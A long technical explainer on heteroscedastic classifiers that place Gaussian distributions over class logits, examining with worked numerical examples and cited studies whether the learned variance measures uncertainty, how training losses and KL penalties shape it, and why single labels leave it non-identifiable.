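# Probability distributions over class logits, and whether their variance measures uncertainty

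## What does it mean to predict a distribution over logits?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed function turns these scores into probabilities. Some methods make the network predict a probability distribution for each logit instead of a single score. The distribution is usually a Gaussian (bell curve), described by its mean, or centre, and its variance, which measures its spread. Researchers hope the variance will be larger for less reliable predictions.

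A neurologist typically needs about two hours to mark the sleep stages in one patient's overnight brain recording (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*). A classifier could label most of the recording and pass the uncertain parts to the neurologist, but only if its measure of uncertainty is reliable.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

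A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, might output the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the logits 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three values.

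Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the label is cat, 1.41 if it is dog, and 2.41 if it is fox. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the training set. Multiplying the logits by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the probability of cat to 0.993 and lowers the loss on a cat label to 0.007. Scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every photograph that the network already classifies correctly. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists this pull of predicted probabilities towards 1.0 among the reasons classifiers become overconfident.

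Logits can also grow with no evidence behind them. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is scaled up far enough, it enters a region that further scaling never leaves, and from there each logit changes at a steady rate. Unless two classes share exactly the same linear function there, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top class's softmax probability approaches one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every starting input. In the toy example, if the logits were proportional to the input, multiplying the photograph by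 ten would give logits of 20, 10 and 0 and a cat probability of 0.99995, although the scaled input looks no more like a cat. Temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all logits by a constant after training, does not prevent this because the gap still grows without limit.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without bound, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. On real images, softmax confidence is a better guide to unfamiliarity than the theorem might suggest. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, trained a small network on three kinds of handwritten digit and then showed it pictures of clothing, to which it reliably gave low confidence. They attribute this to the late layers responding to the features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image (an input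 unlike the training data, called "out-of-distribution" or OOD in the literature) rarely has those features in the usual combinations, so the activations are weaker, the logits are closer together and the confidence drops. This mechanism fails when an unfamiliar image produces last-layer activations similar to those of the training images. A softmax output near one is therefore some evidence that an image is familiar, but unfamiliar images can produce one too.

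### A Gaussian in place of each logit

The Gaussian version of the network has two output layers on top of the same features. One computes the logit means μ_c, and the other, the variance head, computes the logit variances σ_c². To make a prediction, the program draws a random logit for each class, z_c = μ_c + σ_c·ε_c, where ε_c is standard Gaussian noise, and applies the softmax to the drawn logits. It repeats both steps many times and averages the resulting probabilities.

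Keep the means at 2, 1 and 0 and let the standard deviations be 2 for cat and 1 each for dog and fox. Four draws, with the noise picked by hand so that it averages to zero for every class, show what happens:

| Draw | Noise (cat, dog, fox) | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, −1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 |
| 2 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.140, 0.629, 0.231 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 4, 1, −0.5 | 0.943, 0.047, 0.010 |
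| 4 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.331, 0.547, 0.122 |
| Average | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.581, 0.317, 0.102 |

The drawn logits average exactly to the means, but averaging their softmax probabilities lowers the probability of cat from 0.665 to 0.581. The softmax flattens near one, so the draws that favour cat raise its probability less than the other draws lower it. The third draw adds 0.28, and the second subtracts 0.53. The averages are the predictive probabilities. Their cross-entropy loss is 1.15 for a dog label, compared with 1.41 for the plain softmax, and 0.54 for a cat label, compared with 0.41. This suggests that training will favour a large variance when the mean logits favour the wrong class.

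In practice, four draws are far too few. Nobody knows a closed formula for the average, so programs estimate it by sampling. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) used 1,000 draws per prediction at test time in its experiments. This takes less computation than it sounds, because the network runs only once and only the last step repeats.

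### Where the construction came from

The variance output began in regression, where a network predicts a number. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, started from networks that estimate the depth at each pixel of an image and output a variance with each estimate, a design that dates back to Nix and Weigend (1994). The loss for one pixel is (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ², where y is the true depth, ŷ is the estimate and σ² is the predicted variance. A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate but increases the log term. The network learns to predict the variance from its errors, so the training data doesn't need to include correct variances.

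Kendall and Gal then extended the idea to classification by putting the Gaussian on the logits. They tested it on segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as road or pedestrian. Adding the variance head slightly increased the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 67.1 to 67.4 per cent on a dataset of road scenes and from 36.5 to 37.1 per cent on a harder indoor dataset.

Economists used a closely related model much earlier. In a random utility model, a person assigns each option a utility made up of a systematic part and a random disturbance, then picks the option with the highest utility. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper that models moral judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid, traces these models from Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement through Luce's choice axiom to McFadden's 1974 conditional logit. Later economists also let tastes vary at random,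 so that choice probabilities are softmax outputs averaged over a distribution of tastes. These mixed logit models can approximate any random utility model, as *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020) recounts.

Collier and colleagues explained the connection for neural networks. They treat each logit as the systematic part of a class's utility, add noise to it, and take the label to be the class with the highest noisy utility. If the noise is independent across classes and follows the same Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell shape) for each, the probability that a class has the highest utility is exactly its softmax probability. An ordinary classifier therefore already includes noise of a fixed size, and 0.665 is the share of trials in which cat would have the highest utility. A heteroscedastic classifier lets the size of the noise depend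 on the input. Kendall and Gal's model is the special case with Gaussian noise and an ordinary softmax in place of the highest-utility rule. *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (2023) cites both Kendall and Gal and the econometrician Kenneth Train.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, three sources of spread

Kendall and Gal wanted the variance head to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. De Jong and colleagues define it as the uncertainty about the label that remains even with the best possible function, learned from infinitely many samples. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that function, because the training data were few or unlike the present input, or because the model has the wrong form. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce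 aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of a shirt should produce epistemic uncertainty.

The right next step depends on the source of the uncertainty. If a heart recording is itself ambiguous, a second doctor reading it will do no better, and the clinic needs a new recording. If the model has seen too few recordings of that type, a second doctor may be able to interpret it right away.

A variance head may not respect this division. Kendall and Gal assigned its variance to aleatoric uncertainty and estimated epistemic uncertainty separately, by randomly switching off units in the network and measuring how the logits changed. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but in their own classification results, average aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 to 0.264 when a network trained on road scenes was tested on indoor rooms. The epistemic measure rose far more,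 nearly ninefold. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reason to expect the aleatoric rise, which is that inputs with high predicted variance tend to be unusual. De Jong and colleagues argue that no current method adequately quantifies the two kinds of uncertainty separately in classification.

A variance head is one of several ways to get a distribution over outputs. It treats the network's weights as fixed and computes the variance directly from the input, as a recent version of *ZClassifier* (2025) does with a separate mean and variance for each class. A Bayesian last layer puts a distribution over the final weights. Since each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, uncertainty in the weights makes the logits uncertain too. A Dirichlet head outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over probability vectors, rather than a Gaussian over logits. With three classes,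 the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class an average probability of one third, but the first spreads evenly over all possible probability vectors, while the second concentrates near the even split.

All of these methods produce a distribution over probability vectors, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares them on that basis. But a Gaussian from a variance head is meant to describe noisy labels, while one from uncertain weights is meant to describe missing knowledge. If the two Gaussians are identical, they give the same predictive probabilities, and we can't tell from the numbers which kind of uncertainty produced them.

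### How researchers test an uncertainty score

Most tests need a single number per input, such as one minus the highest predictive probability, the entropy of the probabilities (zero when one class has all the probability, largest when all classes are equally likely), or some summary of the variance.

The most common test checks whether the score separates two groups, such as wrong and right predictions, or unfamiliar and familiar inputs. One group is chosen as the positives, the cases to catch. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive above a random member of the other group. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed. The false positive rate at 95 per cent recall is the share of the other group caught by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the positives. Work on unfamiliar inputs often uses the familiar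 ones as the positives, so the rate is then the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions that it made with confidence 0.9, that bin has a gap of 0.1. A low ECE can mislead, though. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model that gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong.

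Negative log-likelihood is the average cross-entropy over the test examples. It is harder to game, because in expectation only the true probabilities achieve the best value. In an abstention test, the model declines to answer on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the tester plots accuracy on the rest against the share declined. This curve also depends on the classifier's overall accuracy, so a better classifier can do better on the test without having a better uncertainty score.

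### What a useful variance would add

Passing these tests is not enough, because the ordinary softmax passes many of them too. A plain network with logits 1.74, 1.13 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.581, 0.317 and 0.102, the same as the Gaussian in the table above. For any single input, then, a softmax can express the averaged probabilities without any variance. The Gaussian may still be useful if training with it leads to better probabilities, for instance when many labels are wrong.

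The spread of a distribution over logits can also be useful. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives each class an average probability of 0.5 on two photographs. For a blurred photograph of an animal, every draw from the distribution gives a softmax probability close to 0.5. For a photograph of a teapot, the draws range from 0.02 to 0.98 and average 0.5. The average probabilities are the same for both photographs, but the variances differ. The variance would add no information if it simply rose whenever the top probability fell.

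Standard tests leave fairly little room for improvement. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 75 and 99 per cent, depending on the dataset and network, and that methods built for the purpose typically add 1 to 5 points. For detecting errors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods scored within 0.014 of a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A logit variance is useful only if it beats these baselines, not just the 0.5 AUROC of random guessing.

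## When does training reward variance, and do the labels determine it?

A network learns its logit variances from ordinary class labels, so their meaning depends on how they affect the training loss. Researchers use two losses that look almost identical in code, but one penalises variance on every example, whatever the label, while the other rewards it on some examples. But many different variances give the second loss the same value.

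### One training step

For the photograph with mean logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the variance head also produces three outputs. They can be any numbers, but a variance must be positive, so the program converts them. Kendall and Gal treat each output as the logarithm of a variance and exponentiate it. *Gaussian Neural Networks*, which predicts variances for hidden units, applies the function log(1 + eˣ) and adds a small constant so that no variance can reach zero.

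The program then draws the logits as before, z_c = μ_c + σ_c·ε_c. This method, called reparameterisation, keeps the randomness in the noise ε, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the program can work out how each drawn logit responds to the network's outputs. Raising μ_c raises z_c by the same amount, and raising σ_c changes z_c by ε_c times as much. Backpropagation works back from the loss through the softmax, then uses these two rates to adjust both output layers and everything beneath them.

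The two losses differ only in the order of the last two operations. The loss of the average first averages the softmax probabilities over the draws, and then takes the negative logarithm of the labelled class's average. The average of the losses takes the negative logarithm for each draw and averages afterwards. Suppose the label is dog, and use the four draws from the earlier table:

| Draw | Probability of dog | Cross-entropy |
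|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.547 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.317 | 1.81 |

With no variance, the loss is 1.41. Over the four draws, the average loss is higher, at 1.81, but the loss of the average probability is lower, at −log 0.317, or 1.15.

With one draw per example, the two losses are equal. With a few draws, the expected loss of the average lies between its true value and the average of the losses. Collier and colleagues found their results robust to the number of training draws. Kendall and Gal use the loss of the average, as does the current textbook treatment by Valdenegro-Toro, who calls the averaged probabilities the "sampling softmax". Kendall and Gal print their formula without the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the network to avoid the right answer.

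### The average of the losses drives variance to zero

For one set of drawn logits, the cross-entropy on label y is −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k). The first term averages to −μ_y because the noise averages to zero, so variance affects the average loss only through the second term, which does not depend on the label. In the example above, variance adds 0.40 to the average loss whether the label is dog, cat or fox.

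To see that the addition is always positive, write A(z) for the second term and add a little more Gaussian noise e, with variance δ, to the logit of class c. A Taylor expansion gives

A(z + e) ≈ A(z) + e·A′ + ½e²·A″,

where the derivatives are with respect to z_c. On average e is zero and e² is δ, so the expected loss rises by ½δ times the average of A″. The first derivative A′ is the softmax probability p_c, and the second is p_c(1 − p_c). Dividing by δ gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance of class c:

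½ E[p_c(1 − p_c)].

The result holds at any variance, not only near zero, because adding independent noise of variance δ to a Gaussian with variance σ² gives a Gaussian with variance σ² + δ. A softmax probability is strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each variance is always positive. Training therefore pushes every variance down on every example, and the best variance is zero unless another term, such as a KL penalty, holds it up.

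Other things being equal, the variance shrinks fastest on ambiguous inputs, where a user would want it to be large. The derivative is 0.125 at p_c = 0.5 and about 0.005 at p_c = 0.99.

The same mistake exists in regression. The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator for a four-legged robot, and the paper on its follow-up says that the follow-up's learned variance effectively captures aleatoric uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt the model from its papers and code and found that the released code computes the squared error of a sampled prediction, (μ + σε − y)². Its expected value is (μ − y)² + σ², so the variance only adds to the loss. The Gaussian likelihood from the previous section divides the squared error by the variance, so predicting some variance can lower the loss. Singh confirmed on synthetic data with a known noise level that the predicted variance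 collapses.

Some researchers average the losses and add terms to counter the shrinkage. *CURVE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2026) predicts from driving footage whether there is a threat of collision. Its network outputs a mean and a log-variance for each of two logits, and the main loss averages the cross-entropy over ten draws. Two further terms act on the average standard deviation of the logits. One encourages it to be at least 0.1 higher on wrong predictions than on right ones, and the other encourages it to be at least 0.5 on wrong predictions. The paper also uses a KL term, but it applies to the network's internal representations of objects and their relations, not to the logits.

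If the network could set each example's variance freely, minimizing these terms together would give an average standard deviation of 0.5, a constant the researchers chose, on wrong training predictions and zero on right ones. The variance may still be a useful signal of error, since they train it directly to be one, but the cross-entropy only lowers it.

### When the loss of the average rewards variance

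The same method works for the loss of the average probability. Extra noise of variance δ on the logit z_c of class c changes the average of p_y, the probability of the labelled class, by ½δ times the second derivative of p_y with respect to z_c. The average therefore rises where p_y curves upward in z_c and falls where it curves downward.

As a function of its own logit, p_y is an S-shaped curve. It bends upward below one half and downward above it, and its second derivative is p_y(1 − p_y)(1 − 2p_y). As a function of a rival's logit, p_y falls along a reversed S, and the second derivative is −p_y·p_c(1 − 2p_c). The loss is −log of the average of p_y, so its derivative is minus these quantities, halved and divided by p_y. Near zero variance this gives:

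- for the labelled class, −½(1 − p_y)(1 − 2p_y)
- for a rival class, ½p_c(1 − 2p_c)

Training increases a variance when its derivative is negative. Variance on the labelled class therefore pays only if that class has a probability below one half, and variance on a rival pays only if the rival has a probability above one half. For the photograph, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the derivatives are:

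| Class | Loss of the average, label cat | Loss of the average, label dog | Average of the losses, any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.055 | −0.110 | +0.111 |
| Dog | +0.062 | −0.193 | +0.092 |
| Fox | +0.037 | +0.037 | +0.041 |

If the label is cat, the network's prediction was correct, and training lowers all three variances. If the label is dog, training raises the variances of dog and cat and lowers the variance of fox.

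Both formulas are cases of ½(1 − 2p_c)(p_c − t_c), where t_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The factor p_c − t_c is the softmax gradient with respect to the mean logit. Suppose the network sees many photographs it can't tell apart, and a share q_c of them have the label c. Averaged over these photographs, the gradient with respect to the variance is ½(1 − 2p_c)(p_c − q_c), which is zero when the predicted probability p_c equals q_c.

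The loss rewards variance when the mean logits give the wrong probabilities, for example 0.9 for a class that only 70% of the labels support. It does not reward variance just because the labels are ambiguous. If the labels are split evenly between two classes and the network already gives each 0.5, the loss does not push the variance up or down.

### A worked example, and loss attenuation

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. If that difference is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the average probability of the first class is well approximated by sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the softmax for two classes. In this approximation, increasing the variance has the same effect as shrinking the mean toward zero.

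Take m = 4. With no variance, the first class gets a probability of 0.982. With s² = 7.64 the square root is 2, and the probability falls to sigmoid(2), or 0.881. (Integrating numerically gives 0.888.) The losses are:

| | Label agrees with the prediction | Label disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| No variance | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Variance 7.64, loss of the average | 0.127 | 2.13 |
| Variance 7.64, average of the losses | 0.18 | 4.18 |

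Under the loss of the average, variance lowers the loss by 1.89 on a confidently wrong example and raises it by 0.11 on a confidently right one. Variance therefore lowers the total loss if more than about one in eighteen such examples has the other label. Under the average of the losses, variance raises the loss by 0.165 whichever label is correct.

The variance also changes how strongly each example affects the mean, m. Without variance, the wrong example pushes m down with a gradient of magnitude 0.98, and the right example pushes it up with a gradient of magnitude 0.018. With variance 7.64, the magnitudes are 0.44 and 0.06. The network can reduce the influence of a training example by predicting a high variance for it, which should help when the label is a mistake. Kendall and Gal call this loss attenuation, and first described it for regression.

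Attenuation works differently in classification. Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023), in *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise*, derived the gradient of the Kendall and Gal loss with respect to the mean logits. It has the ordinary form, prediction minus label, but the prediction is an average over the draws that gives more weight to those favouring the given label. A network can therefore fit a wrong label partly by adding noise, because some of the noisy draws will favour that label. With two classes, the average probability of the labelled class on a wrong prediction rises towards one half as the variance grows but never passes it, so the loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69.

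A network with enough capacity will shift its mean logits to agree with the labels, because this can bring the loss near zero. Large networks can fit every training label, including the mistaken ones. Once every labelled class has a probability above one half, every rival class is below one half, and the formulas above give the loss a positive derivative with respect to every variance, so training no longer rewards variance on any example.

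The penalty on variance also shrinks as the labelled class becomes more probable. At a probability of 0.99, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's variance is only 0.005, so the variance may stay roughly where earlier training, or even the initial weights, left it. Whether the penalty reduces the variance or leaves it there, the variance carries no information about mistakes on new photographs, because the network makes no mistakes on the training photographs that it could learn from.

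Englesson and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting when they trained a heteroscedastic classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with some of the labels replaced at random. Its accuracy on correctly labelled validation images rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the false labels. They also explain why random mistakes are hard for a variance head. Their own method, like Kendall and Gal's, attenuates an example by predicting a variance that suits its label. If annotators tend to call cats dogs, the network can learn that pattern from the images, but it can find random mistakes only by memorising individual examples. Once it has memorised an example, it can fit its label without attenuating it.

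### The labels leave the variance open

In the worked example, a mean of 4 with a variance of 7.64 gives a probability of about 0.88. So do a mean of 2 with no variance and a mean of 6 with a variance of 20.4. These settings fit well if 88 per cent of the labels at such inputs belong to the first class and badly if 70 per cent do, but the fit is the same for all three. The loss of the average depends on the mean and variance only through the predictive probability, so single labels cannot favour one setting over another, however many there are.

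The same holds for any number of classes. Any Gaussian over the logits, correlated or not, gives some predictive probabilities p. A plain classifier with zero variance and a logit of log p_c for each class c gives the same probabilities, because exp(log p_c) = p_c and the probabilities already sum to one. The Gaussian and the plain classifier therefore have the same loss on every possible label, so the labels can't determine the variance. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable.

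The regression version doesn't have this problem, which may explain why the extension to classification looked natural. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a wall and the measurements at similar inputs are 9.8, 10.1 and 10.4 metres. Their average and spread can determine a mean and a variance separately. Labels such as cat, cat and dog have only proportions, so once the network has the proportion of cats right, the labels contain nothing more for a variance to describe. Kendall and Gal themselves call heteroscedastic classifiers peculiar models, because "technically any classification task has input-dependent uncertainty". An ordinary softmax already expresses that uncertainty.

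Even in regression, the variance includes both noise and whatever the model has failed to learn. For a fixed estimate ŷ, the Gaussian loss is lowest when σ² equals the expected squared error. If the distance averages 10 metres with a noise variance of 1, and the network estimates 12, the best variance is 1 + 2² = 5. *Gaussian Neural Networks* makes this point against the common assumption that variance heads isolate aleatoric uncertainty.

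Researchers can make the variance identifiable by turning classification back into regression. Englesson and colleagues convert each label into a target point in logit space and apply the Gaussian likelihood there. For a single example, the best variance is then the squared distance between the mean logit and the target. A label that gives one class a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so they first smooth it by spreading 1 per cent of the probability evenly over all classes. The best variance therefore depends on the amount of smoothing as well as the data. With ten classes, smoothing by 1 per cent puts the target at a logit of about 6.9, and the best variance for a mean logit of 0 is 48. Smoothing by 10 per cent would put the target at 4.5 and reduce that variance to 20.

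### What a second label would add

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a model that predicts from X-rays whether a broken bone needs a cast. It gives 50 per cent to a large group of scans that it can't tell apart. Every scan might be ambiguous, with doctors splitting evenly on each, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not. With one label per scan, both scenarios produce the same data, half yes and half no.

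A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan distinguishes the two scenarios, because the doctors disagree on half of the scans in the first and on none in the second. The probability that both say yes is the average of p² over the group, which equals the square of the average of p plus the variance of p. Single labels give the average of p, so the variance can be calculated once each scan has a second label.

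In the worked example, suppose that the logits are drawn once per photograph, so two annotators who label the same photograph share a draw. With a mean of 2 and no variance, they disagree on about 21 per cent of photographs. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 7.64, they disagree on about 11 per cent. A researcher could therefore use pairs of labels to find out which model is right, but could not do so with single labels.

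But this depends on both labels sharing one draw of the noise. If each label has its own fresh noise, as when the variance is read as labelling noise, the two labels are independent given the photograph. The annotators then disagree on about a fifth of photographs under either model, and more labels per photograph would not distinguish the models. On that reading, the logit variance has no observable effect beyond the predictive probabilities. Repeated labels can still measure how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model treats alike. That variation is epistemic uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal's variance head was not meant to capture.

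Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Their classifier for ten classes has 100 outputs, one for each possible pair of labels, and trains on pairs with ordinary cross-entropy. The variance estimate for a class y is p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)], where p(y) is the model's probability for y and p(y | y) is its probability for y given that the first annotator chose y. In the X-ray example with ambiguous scans, the first opinion doesn't change the probability, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. With the mixed group, the first opinion raises the probability to 1, so the estimate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The paper proves that if the model's probabilities for pairs are calibrated, this estimate equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities over the inputs that the model groups together.

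They tested it on CIFAR-10H, in which more than 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the vote shares are close to the true probabilities. After pretraining on another relabelled set, they used half of these images for training and validation and half for evaluation. The table gives each method's average predicted variance and average squared error, both summed over classes. The two numbers should match. The last two columns come from a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels.

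| Method | Predicted variance | Squared error | Predicted, harder version | Squared error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Distance-aware network alone | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
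| Dirichlet head | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's predicted variance stayed at 0.014 while its error nearly tripled. The distance-aware network, which is built to respond to how far an input lies from the training data, was 94.9 per cent accurate with and without pair prediction, so improving its variance estimate did not reduce its accuracy. Johnson and colleagues did not include a Gaussian variance head in the comparison. They trained every method on both labels of each pair, giving them to the competing methods as separate examples, so the advantage came from predicting the labels jointly and not from having more of them.

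Predicting several labels together also matters for decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes two agents with different beliefs about a coin. One believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other gives probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both give 2/3 to heads on the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. The second agent would learn from a single trial toss how every later toss will land, and the first would learn almost nothing, so the second should value that toss much more.

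*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a model can have a low loss on single labels and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. If its loss on joint predictions is low, the decisions are close to the best possible. The paper's networks take a random input, called an epistemic index, and hold it fixed while predicting several labels. The shared index makes the labels depend on one another in the joint prediction, as the shared draw did for the two annotators. The labels may belong to different images, so a researcher can score joint predictions without collecting two labels for each image.

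Repeated labels are not always available. Ahdritz and colleagues point out, for example, that a health outcome happens only once per patient. Where they are available, k labels per input determine the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities (the average, then the average square, and so on), and two labels are enough to split some measures of uncertainty into their aleatoric and epistemic parts. For Ahdritz and colleagues' method of correcting a trained classifier, however, the number of examples needed grows like the number of classes raised to the power k, so with ten classes, going from two labels per input to four multiplies it by about 100.

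### Is the variance still a useful constraint?

A variance head may still be useful even though log p can reproduce any prediction. That result holds for each input separately, whereas a network must produce its logits for all inputs from the same weights. A mean and a variance may be easier to learn under that constraint than the single set of logits that would replace them.

Suppose the last hidden layer has one feature for how cat-like an animal looks compared with a dog, and another for how blurred the photograph is. An ordinary output layer adds up weighted features, so blur can push its predictions towards cat or towards dog, but can't push them all towards 0.5. A variance head makes this possible because a larger variance shrinks the mean logit towards zero. In the two-class formula, the head acts as a temperature that depends on the input. The layers beneath could learn to do the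 same thing by weakening the cat feature when the photograph is blurred, so how much the head helps depends on how hard that is for them to learn.

The experiments support a benefit of this kind. Collier and colleagues corrupted the labels of two image datasets at rates that differed between classes. They then compared their classifier, whose noise depends on the input, with one whose noise was constant, over 25 pairs of runs with matching random seeds. Their classifier had significantly better likelihood and accuracy on both datasets.

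That result required the right softmax temperature, a constant τ that divides the drawn logits during both training and testing. Kendall and Gal's method corresponds to τ = 1, and the best values in these experiments were 3 on one dataset and 10 on the other. Dividing the drawn logits by τ is the same as dividing their mean and standard deviation by τ. The network could have learned those smaller values without the temperature, so the temperature makes no new predictions possible. It changes the gradients and the scale at which the output layers start, so it must affect the results through the course of training. Collier and colleagues make the same point when they contrast it with temperature scaling after training, which leaves the accuracy unchanged.

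*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021), a later paper by the same group, let the noise on different classes be correlated. Tuning the temperature and modelling the correlations together worked significantly better than doing either alone. A plain softmax can produce any probabilities that correlated noise can, so this improvement must also come from what is easier for the network to learn.

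The defence therefore supports using input-dependent noise to improve a classifier's probabilities, but it doesn't support treating the variance as a measure of uncertainty. Like weight decay (a penalty on large weights), this noise can be a good way to train a classifier, and it should be compared with other ways of improving the same probabilities. The paired tests scored likelihood and accuracy, and neither would change if each photograph had a different mean and variance that gave the same probabilities.

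## What does a KL penalty do to the variance?

Training on the average of the losses shrinks every logit variance towards zero, and training on the loss of the average lets many different variances fit the labels equally well. Some researchers therefore add a KL term to the loss, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted Gaussian and a fixed reference Gaussian. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The term keeps the variance from vanishing, but the variance may still not measure uncertainty. For the usual losses, we can check this by solving for the variance.

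The KL term discussed here acts on Gaussian logits. KL terms are also used on distributions over a network's weights and on Dirichlet distributions. In the Dirichlet case, *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats the KL term as an ordinary penalty that can change the scale of the outputs.

### The penalty on one logit

Take a logit with predicted mean μ and variance σ², and a reference Gaussian with mean m and variance 1. The KL divergence is

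½[(μ − m)² + σ² − log σ² − 1].

The first term pulls the mean towards m. The σ² term pushes the variance down and the −log σ² term pushes it up, and the two balance at σ² = 1. A variance of 4 adds 0.81 to the penalty, a variance of 0.01 adds 1.81, and the penalty grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. For several independent logits, the total penalty is the sum of the individual penalties, as *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) derives from the general formula for correlated Gaussians.

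The balance point of 1 comes from the choice of reference distribution, not from the data. If the reference has variance s², the balance point moves to s², so the researcher who picks the reference also picks the size of the learned variance. The weight λ on the KL term in the training loss multiplies both the variance and mean terms, so a large λ keeps the variance from shrinking and also pulls the mean harder toward the reference mean.

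The KL penalty can keep variances from becoming too small or too large, because it rises as the variance moves away from 1 in either direction. *Data Uncertainty Learning in Face Recognition* (Chang, Lan and colleagues, 2020) adds it because the network would otherwise predict a tiny variance for every face. Liang and colleagues added it, with a weight of 0.001, to stop the variances of their driving model's internal representations from inflating.

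### Solving for the variance

The simplest case is a network whose cross-entropy uses only the mean logits. The KL term is then the only part of the loss that contains the variance, so the best variance is 1 for every input, whatever the value of λ. The variance head therefore learns to output the same value for a sharp photograph of a cat and an unrecognizable blur.

In models that encode each input as a Gaussian, researchers regard this outcome as a failure and call it collapse. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) notes that the variance part of the KL is zero only when the variance is 1 for all data. Confusingly, other authors use "collapse" for a variance that falls to zero. A KL term prevents the variance from falling to zero but encourages it to become 1 for all data.

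If the network instead trains on the average of the losses, the cross-entropy adds its own downward pull of ½E[p(1 − p)], where p is the softmax probability of the class and the average runs over the random draws. Setting the total derivative to zero gives

½E[p(1 − p)] + ½λ(1 − 1/σ²) = 0, and so 1/σ² = 1 + E[p(1 − p)]/λ.

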